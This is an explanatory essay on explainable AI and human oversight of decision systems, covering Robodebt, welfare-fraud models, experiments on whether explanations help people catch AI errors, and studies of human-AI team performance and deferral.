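Someone who receives an explanation may benefit from not knowing what it contains. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real loans of $10,000 from a private American lender. Participants acted as loan officers and could choose to see an AI's prediction of default risk, together with an explanation. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents. For others, a one-dollar bonus depended on whether the borrower repaid.

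Participants with money at stake were more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that they avoided explanations 8.8 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 19.5%. These figures imply that about 54% of participants with money at stake avoided explanations, compared with about 45% of those who received a fixed bonus.

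Paying participants for repayment made them less willing to look at the explanations. The difference faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so participants seem to have been avoiding finding out that the AI marked down women or non-White borrowers, rather than simply skipping reading that wouldn't earn them anything. When explanations did show this, participants were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation would have made the most profit.

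Chan found another obstacle besides guilt in a second experiment, which measured how much participants would pay for an explanation. They undervalued explanations even when these complemented information they already had and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through how they would respond to each thing an explanation might reveal.

A dollar is a small incentive, and the participants had no job or professional reputation to protect. A bank employee with a sales target might have a stronger reason to look away, but she might also have to defend her decision to an auditor. We can't tell from the experiment which would matter more.

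Australian officials avoided unwelcome information when far more was at stake. In August 2018, the solicitors Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not allow it to calculate benefits by averaging. The department never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it. The government had also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's clumsier parts, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

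### When disclosure lets outsiders act

Defenders of transparency can reply that an explanation is enough if journalists, lawyers or rival politicians can use it, even if it doesn't persuade the organisation that runs the system. Amsterdam provides some support for this view. The city gave Lighthouse several versions of its model and ran tests on real applications for the journalists. They found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not looked for.

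Outside scrutiny sometimes comes too late for the people affected. Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED* used freedom of information law to obtain Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model and found that it appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill. Their investigation came out in 2023, but according to *Rotterdam risk score* the city used the system only between 2017 and 2021.

The end of Robodebt itself is the best example. Because averaging was simple, people outside government could work out what was wrong with it. The Australian Council of Social Service described the errors in a letter to the minister in December 2016. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, later published an article on why averaging was unlawful. A tribunal member relied on the article in a 2018 decision, and the article and decision together led the Department of Social Services to ask for the advice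 it then left in draft.

Two people with debts, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Department of Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over matching periods. The government settled with Amato and accepted a court declaration to that effect. In November it announced that it would stop raising debts from tax data alone.

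Outsiders who understood the rule were therefore essential, but they needed a court that could bind the government, and getting to that point took almost three years from the first wave of public complaints. The Commission's recommendations also cover both information and the means to use it. It recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their business rules to independent experts, that people have a clear path to review, and that a public body have the power to monitor and audit the systems.

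In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court approved a further A$112 million in June 2021 (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of about A$3,800 each. Services Australia expects the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), about ten years after the online system opened.

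## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

Most people who received a Robodebt letter could do nothing about the rule behind it. A caseworker in the benefits office can do more if she has the authority to override a score and the time to look into the claim. Suppose the office adds an explanation to every score, hoping she will notice more of the wrong scores.

Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help people catch a system's errors, usually by showing some people the system's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them notice errors, so the results are easy to misread.

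### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study this question. The theory describes how people pick out a signal from noise, and here the signal is an error in the system's output. Whether an overseer reports an error depends on her *sensitivity*, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her *response bias*, or how readily she objects when something looks suspicious. A caseworker who objected to every score would catch every error even if she couldn't tell wrong scores from right ones.

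In the basic version of the theory, every output looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so she can't separate them perfectly. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Researchers write this distance as d′. The caseworker objects whenever an output looks more suspicious than her threshold, k, measured from the centre of the curve for right outputs:

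share of wrong outputs she catches = Φ(d′ − k)

share of right outputs she overrides = Φ(−k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and 100 of them are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong verdict corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error. Without explanations, the caseworker has a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1, so she catches 50% of the wrong verdicts and overrides about 16% of the right ones.

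The office then tries two kinds of explanation, both of which raise her threshold to 1.5. A merely persuasive explanation leaves her sensitivity at 1, while a more informative one doubles it to 2.

| | Wrong verdicts she catches | Wrong verdicts she misses | Right verdicts she overrides | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 50 | 143 | 193 |
| Persuasive explanation | 31 | 69 | 60 | 129 |
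| Informative explanation | 69 | 31 | 60 | 91 |
| Model alone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the persuasive explanation, the caseworker makes 64 fewer errors overall but misses 69 wrong verdicts instead of 50. Her accuracy improves only because she overrides fewer correct verdicts, and the office could get more of that benefit by letting the model decide alone. An office that measured only accuracy would still call the explanation a success.

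Only the informative explanation brings the total number of errors below 100, and the caseworker could reduce it further by objecting less often. With a sensitivity of 2, her best threshold is about 2.1, which leaves about 70 errors. With a sensitivity of 1, her best threshold is about 2.7. She would then object to only about eight verdicts in 1,000, and 99 errors would remain. A person with low sensitivity can hardly reduce the number of errors when the model is already fairly accurate.

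(The total treats all errors as equally bad. An office that cared far more about missed errors than about needless overrides might prefer the caseworker without the persuasive explanation, in spite of her 193 errors.)

An experiment has to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the example of two forensic analysts whose results look identical, and argues that researchers should also examine where people set their thresholds.

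Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness, and that choice mattered a great deal in Amsterdam. Gaube and colleagues point out that successful monitoring depends on the quality of the available cues and on whether the overseer can interpret them. An explanation can therefore raise the overseer's sensitivity only if it gives her a cue that separates wrong outputs from right ones and she recognises it.

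### Early results that looked encouraging

By 2021 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

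Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was either a review with influential words highlighted or an argument for an answer to a logic question. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and those judging reviews could earn bonuses for beating the AI.

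On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. In none of the three tasks did adding explanations make participants significantly more accurate than showing the answer and confidence alone.

On beer reviews and logic questions, participants who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to participants, who may then have learned to rely on it less.

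Poor explanations were not the only cause. One of the researchers selected convincing phrases by hand for some participants, and this didn't significantly improve their accuracy on reviews either. Another version highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure of, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Participants who doubted an answer still had to work out the right one.

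In a 2023 trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a biased model. In the trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, for example by patient age. Heatmaps could have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image.

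The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used a biased model without heatmaps, and by 9.1 points when they used one with heatmaps. This 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with more practice using heatmaps might have done better, but a hospital that simply added heatmaps could not have relied on clinicians to notice the bias.

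### Fluent reasons from language models

These older explanations were mostly highlighted words and heatmaps. Language models can write reasons in ordinary sentences, which people find easier to follow and may also find harder to reject.

In a field experiment by Lane and colleagues, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 submissions to an innovation competition. Written rationales made them follow the AI's recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions.

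Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive a model's reasons were. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Some also saw the model's reasons, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to make participants less likely to skip it.

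Marusich and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though they had expected it to fall. The kind of explanation did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03), and they found evidence that the narratives increased reliance on wrong predictions as well as right ones. An analysis they had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive texts may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

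These participants had little chance of using the reasons to find errors. GPT-4o could argue that a student who studied very little would probably fail, and the participant could see in the table that the student did study very little, but the student might still have passed.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows most clearly how explanations can change how often people agree with a system without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 240 people saw advertisements for used cars and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car, and some participants also saw its reasons, its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, or both. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

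| What participants saw | Right verdicts they accepted | Wrong verdicts they overrode | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| All verdicts and reasons | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The richest display raised accuracy by about five percentage points, yet participants who saw it overrode fewer of the wrong verdicts. Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a sensitivity of about 0.3 without the extra information and 0.4 with it. Their threshold rose by much more, from about 0.5 to about 0.75. (This is a rough calculation, since it treats all participants and all cars as alike.)

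Both groups would have done better by accepting all of the system's verdicts, which were right 75% of the time. Across the experiment, participants overrode a right verdict in 20.8% of all decisions and a wrong one in only 9.7%.

Reasons alone had a smaller effect, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, mostly because people accepted more right verdicts. They didn't measurably change how often people overrode wrong verdicts, so they may have done less harm than the separate verdicts did. But they showed no sign of helping people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

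Participants seem to have treated agreement between the photographs and the technical details as proof that the verdict was right. It wasn't, because the researchers kept the overall verdict 75% accurate whether or not the two agreed. When they agreed, showing participants the agreement reduced the share of wrong verdicts they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing the disagreement made almost no difference. The benefits office could have the same problem if it displayed several reassuring indicators that all came from one model.

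### Logic questions that people got right more often

An experiment on LSAT questions had a very different result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten difficult questions to 80 university students and paid them for each correct answer. ChatGPT-5 answered each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. One group of twenty students saw only its answers. A second group of twenty also saw its explanations, a third also saw explanations by human experts, and a fourth also saw its stated probability for each option.

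| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong. If the explanations had only made them more willing to agree with it, they would have done worse on the questions it got wrong. They were also the only group to beat the 60% that ChatGPT-5 scored on its own.

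The explanations may have helped students solve the question, whether or not they were checking the AI's answer. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on all four options and say how each related to the argument in the question. A student could compare the comments and might see that the one on another option made more sense than the one on the AI's answer. No group saw the comments without the answer, so we can't separate help with solving the question from help with checking the AI.

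This result is tentative because each group made only 80 decisions on questions that the AI got wrong, so the improvement from 27.5% to 47.5% means 38 right answers instead of 22. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which is probably a mistake in one of the two places. No group answered the questions without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have done better alone. Even the best group gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong.

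The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which a person chooses the missing panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

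In a second experiment with 100 students, none of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. Students who read explanations from a language model recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups may have been due to chance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to turn a verbal description back into shapes. But the puzzle experiments also used different AI models from the LSAT experiment, so the task may not be the only reason the results differed.

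### Mazes and the effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seemed to do. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check. For example, someone checking an AI's estimate of the calories in a meal may have to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

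To vary the effort, they used mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

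The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Highlighted paths made no clear difference in the small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. In the large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this reduction in both the medium and large mazes, so one of their two main predictions failed.

The other experiments support the general idea. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more effort to check than a line drawn on the maze, because people have to trace the route themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a correct answer. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or when the maze was harder.

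A maze is a very favourable test of explanations because the simulated AI always drew its path faithfully, and every wrong path contained a visible fault. When a model wrongly flags a benefit claim, its explanation can cite a sensible reason, such as a mismatch in income, and may contain no visible fault.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) might reconcile these results. It argues that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Many explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. A person can learn exactly which words made a model call a review positive and still not know whether the review is positive.

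They compare good explanations to the solutions of certain mathematical problems. It can take a very long time to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring quickly by looking at each connection. Similarly, finding a way through a large maze is slow, but following a highlighted path is quick.

Their most striking example concerns an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Suppose its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts its right answers and solves the remaining images herself:

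0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

She reaches 82%, which is better than either could do alone. Blake follows the same policy but is only 50% accurate alone, so he reaches 55%. A very weak AI can therefore help if people can check it. But Blake still gets nearly half of the images wrong, because he can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results and judged whether the explanations in each let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where the explanations did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

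A perfect split like this is a little suspicious, because Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known. Two of the studies gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld say the study with interactive rationales allowed verification and the other did not. They may be right, but a critic could say they called an explanation verifiable because it worked. To rule this out, researchers would have to first measure how long people take to check an answer, and only then find out whether the explanation improves their decisions.

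The newer experiments test the theory more fairly, since Fok and Weld couldn't have fitted it to them. The table below also includes the older experiments whose results are easiest to compare. Its middle column is a judgement about each task, because the experiments didn't all measure the effort of checking in the same way.

| Task and explanation | Does the explanation make checking much cheaper? | Did people catch more errors? | Does this fit? |
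|---|---|---|---|
| Large mazes, highlighted path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium mazes, highlighted path | Probably | No clear change | Poorly |
| LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's comments on each option | Probably | Yes | Yes, with doubts |
| Visual puzzles, description in words | Probably not | No clear change | Yes |
| Beer reviews, highlighted words | No | No, fewer | Yes |
| Book reviews, highlighted words | No | Slightly more | No |
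| Used-car prices, written reasons | No | No clear change | Yes |
| Income and exam results, written reasons | No | No, probably fewer | Yes |

The account explains the negative results well. People can't tell what a car is worth from a written argument that it is overpriced, or whether a student failed from a list of reasons why she might. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* makes the same connection, noting that its explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

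The result for medium mazes is harder to explain. Following a highlighted path should be easier than searching a grid of 625 squares, yet the highlighting made no clear difference. Perhaps people already found these mazes easy enough that the path saved too little effort to change their behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, but the theory becomes untestable if we explain every failure by deciding afterwards that the saving was too small.

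The book reviews suggest that people can also catch errors without what Fok and Weld call verification. If the AI's mistakes are obvious, an odd explanation might prompt people to look again and trust their own reading. Fok and Weld allow for a similar case, where an explanation reveals a fatal flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung.

Some researchers think explanations rarely help people catch a system's errors, because a model often makes a wrong decision for a believable reason. It can also make a right decision for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the reason may then reject the decision too. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

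The LSAT result matches a prediction that Fok and Weld made about a different, hypothetical maze task, in which people had to find the nearest of three exits. Showing them only the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit would hardly help, because another exit might be nearer. They could compare the exits if they saw the shortest path to each one. ChatGPT-5's comments on all four options could have helped students in the same way.

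But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations did not help people recover from errors. Fok and Weld classify those explanations as not allowing verification. The experts' texts might have been harder to use because the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option, whereas ChatGPT-5 only had to describe how each option related to the question. If so, arguing for an answer may help people less than describing the alternatives. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could give each kind of text to a different group of students, with the same questions and AI answers, and time how long they take to find an error.

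### From explanation to evidence

For some questions, the evidence itself may help people most. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the two documents each verdict was based on. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they also saw an explanation.

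This measures what people found useful, not how many errors they caught. People also don't always read the evidence available to them. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one of the AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own study, participants could open the documents without leaving the page, but they used the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People may sometimes rely on a fluent summary instead of using it to help them check the evidence.

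In an early trial of the experiment, people often ignored the AI and focused on the documents, because reading the documents was enough to decide whether the claim was true. The researchers had to add a time limit and change the question to make people pay attention to the AI. If evidence can settle a question this easily, an overseer hardly needs to know how the model works to catch its errors.

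The benefits office could use this when it designs its screen. A feature attribution might show the caseworker that the income mismatch contributed most to the score of 91. A more useful note would include the employer's name, the weeks in which it reported wages, and the date the claimant said she left the job. The caseworker would then know which date to ask the employer about.

Such a check may be able to show that a flag was mistaken but not that it was justified. If the employer confirms that it kept reporting wages by mistake, the reason for the flag disappears, though the rest of the claim could still be wrong. If the employer says that the claimant was still working, the caseworker has confirmed undeclared income but still doesn't know whether she meant to deceive anyone.

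For other decisions, people can't check the AI's prediction at the time. A bail judge can verify a defendant's criminal record, but not whether he will miss his court date next month. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications that are identical in every recorded respect. One borrower later repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the AI's advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are.

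This seems a fairer way to judge an individual loan officer. But an overseer who always follows whichever party is more accurate on average will never catch that party's errors, so she also needs to know when the AI is less reliable than usual. She can't learn this from an explanation if the data contain no sign of it. She would have to find new information, as the caseworker does when she phones the employer.

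Fok and Weld also claim that an explanation needn't be faithful to help with a single decision. A path through a maze that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is reachable, even if the AI found it by some other method. In the benefits office, a note about payroll dates could help the caseworker find a mistake even if the model had relied on the claimant's changes of address.

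She would correct that one claim, but the note would mislead anyone who used it to investigate the model. An analyst who read a thousand such notes would conclude that the model relied mainly on wages, and might never discover that it penalised people for moving. A claimant who received the note wouldn't know about that penalty, so she couldn't object to it.

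## When do people and AI systems decide better together than apart?

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, people who saw an AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people alone or the AI alone. On average, though, the human-AI pairs that researchers have tested do not outperform the better of the two working alone.

### The best a team could do

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out the usual definition of complementary team performance. A team achieves it when its error is lower than the smaller of the two separate errors:

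team's error < min(person's error, AI's error)

Suppose the caseworker and the fraud model each judge the same 100 claims without seeing the other's answer.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Caseworker wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The caseworker makes 30 errors and the model makes 20, so the team has to make fewer than 20 to do better than either alone. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 90 of the 100 claims right, missing only the 10 that both got wrong. The most they can get right this way depends on how many errors they share. If the caseworker were also wrong on all 20 of the model's errors, choosing between their answers could never beat the model alone.

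If every answer is yes or no, the model and the caseworker disagree on 30 claims. The model is right in 20 of these and the caseworker in 10. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would give 75 correct decisions, and always siding with the model would give 80. To beat the model, the caseworker has to pick the right side in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, which is difficult for someone whose first answer was wrong in two-thirds of them.

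She gets no warning about the 10 claims where both are wrong, because the two answers agree. A phone call might still reveal the mistake. Choosing between the two existing answers can therefore get at most 90 claims right, though a pair that finds new information can exceed that limit.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this ceiling on 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is being deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and combined the answers of three people on each question. These small committees were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Perfect selection between them would have reached 78.0%. (The researchers kept only tasks on which an AI model had scored below 70% in screening, so these figures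 say little about how accurate AI is in general.)

A second AI model would have been a less useful partner than a person. Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, and choosing the correct answer whenever either model had it would have given 74.9% accuracy on the test questions. Doing the same with people and either model would have given between 78.1% and 79.1%.

### Why teams fall short of it

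Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, has studied how people combine an AI's prediction with their own judgment. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed him about two experiments with classification algorithms, which assign a probability to an answer.

In the first experiment, fact-checkers saw the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and some overrode it even when it was 95% confident. Moehring attributes most of this to overconfidence, since the fact-checkers treated their own information as much more accurate than it was.

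In the second experiment, more than 225 radiologists had access to an AI. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but on average it didn't improve their assessments. Compared with working without it, they did better when its predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain.

Part of the reason was that they gave the AI too little weight. They also counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI has looked at the same X-ray and also reports 50%, so its report gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

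*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out mathematically what happens if people keep ignoring this overlap. Past a certain level of capability, the AI does better alone than a person does with its help. If the overlap is moderate, that level is higher than the person's own ability, so she and a slightly better AI can still decide better together than either would alone. If the overlap is severe, the AI does better without her as soon as it is more capable than she is.

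This result assumes that people and AI keep looking at the same information. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using. The benefits office could instead change the caseworker's job, so that she spends more time on phone calls and less on rereading records the model has already processed.

### What the experiments add up to

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

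People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured performance would have done better, on average, to use just the stronger of the two.

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of one experimental design that researchers applied to several tasks:

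| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain both rows, though they did not test it directly. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements they studied, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the AI makes it.

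The type of task mattered too. People and AI systems did worse together than apart when they had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Decisions about benefits, bail and diagnosis are mostly choices among fixed options.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and they plan to keep the analysis up to date in the same way. The figures from October 2026 follow the same pattern as the earlier ones.

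| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Team against the better member | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (171 results) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of g = 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. That is a substantial benefit, but small studies reported larger gains, which can be a sign that others with weaker results went unpublished.

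The comparison with the better member is less certain. It is based on 54 experiments, while 451 compared the team with people alone. Most researchers did not measure how the AI performed alone, so their results cannot be used to tell whether the person contributed anything. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The experiments also differ so much that neither average can be used to predict the result in a particular office. People checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

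In the newer analysis, teams that divided the work between the person and the AI did better on both comparisons. Teams in which the AI explained its output showed larger gains over people alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Both findings are exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

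The explanations may simply have made people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. Bansal and colleagues raised this possibility about earlier experiments. The finding about divided work is more promising, because only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task from the start.

### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

The simplest way to divide the work, which computer scientists call deferral, is for the AI to decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Suppose the fraud model's confidence is lowest on 25 of the 100 claims. It would get 12 of those right, and the caseworker would get 17. If she takes over those 25, the office gets 80 − 12 + 17 = 85 claims right. That is more than either would get right alone, and she has four times as long for each claim as if she reviewed all 100.

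Deferral works only if the model's confidence predicts its mistakes and the person is better than the model on the cases it hands over, though not necessarily overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web and rated the sentence as accurate or inaccurate, repeating this 50 times. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of ratings that agreed with the majority.

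The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters working without it was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the people on 71.3%. Letting people decide those 280 sentences produced about 30 more correct answers and raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The improvement is real but small, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off from among those that gave the best results on the same sentences, whereas an office has to set its cut-off before it knows the answers. Other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement does not depend on using exactly 62%.

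Shi and colleagues, including Jain, ran that harder test. They fitted their rules on one set of questions and applied them to others, including two kinds of task not used in the fitting. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone, though some combinations gained. An office that wants to use deferral therefore needs evidence from its own claims, since a rule that works for checking facts may fail elsewhere.

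*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) has a different aim, which may suit an office better. The goal is to automate as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit, and the paper examines how many expert evaluations that requires. By a simple calculation, an office that wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of its released decisions are wrong would have to check at least 59 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. If it found even one, it would have to check more.

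### Deciding first, or seeing no verdict

Other arrangements keep the person involved in every case but change what she sees and when. Cognitive forcing makes her think before she can rely on the AI, for instance by requiring her own decision before the advice appears. Jain and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and others as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. That makes sense if people accept advice to save effort, because someone who has already worked out an answer saves little by accepting the AI's.

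Even if the caseworker decides before she sees the score, she still doesn't know which answer is right. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants always decided before they saw the advice, but they still switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. The office could, however, record her first answers and use them to fill in its own table of 100 claims, which would show whether she and the model make different mistakes. It can't learn this if she always sees the score first.

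Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, suggests that AI systems should not recommend a decision. In his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, a person proposes a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it. For example, a caseworker who suspects a payroll error might learn that two other records confirm the date the claimant left her job, but that the employer also reported overtime in the disputed weeks. The caseworker would then have to weigh this evidence herself.

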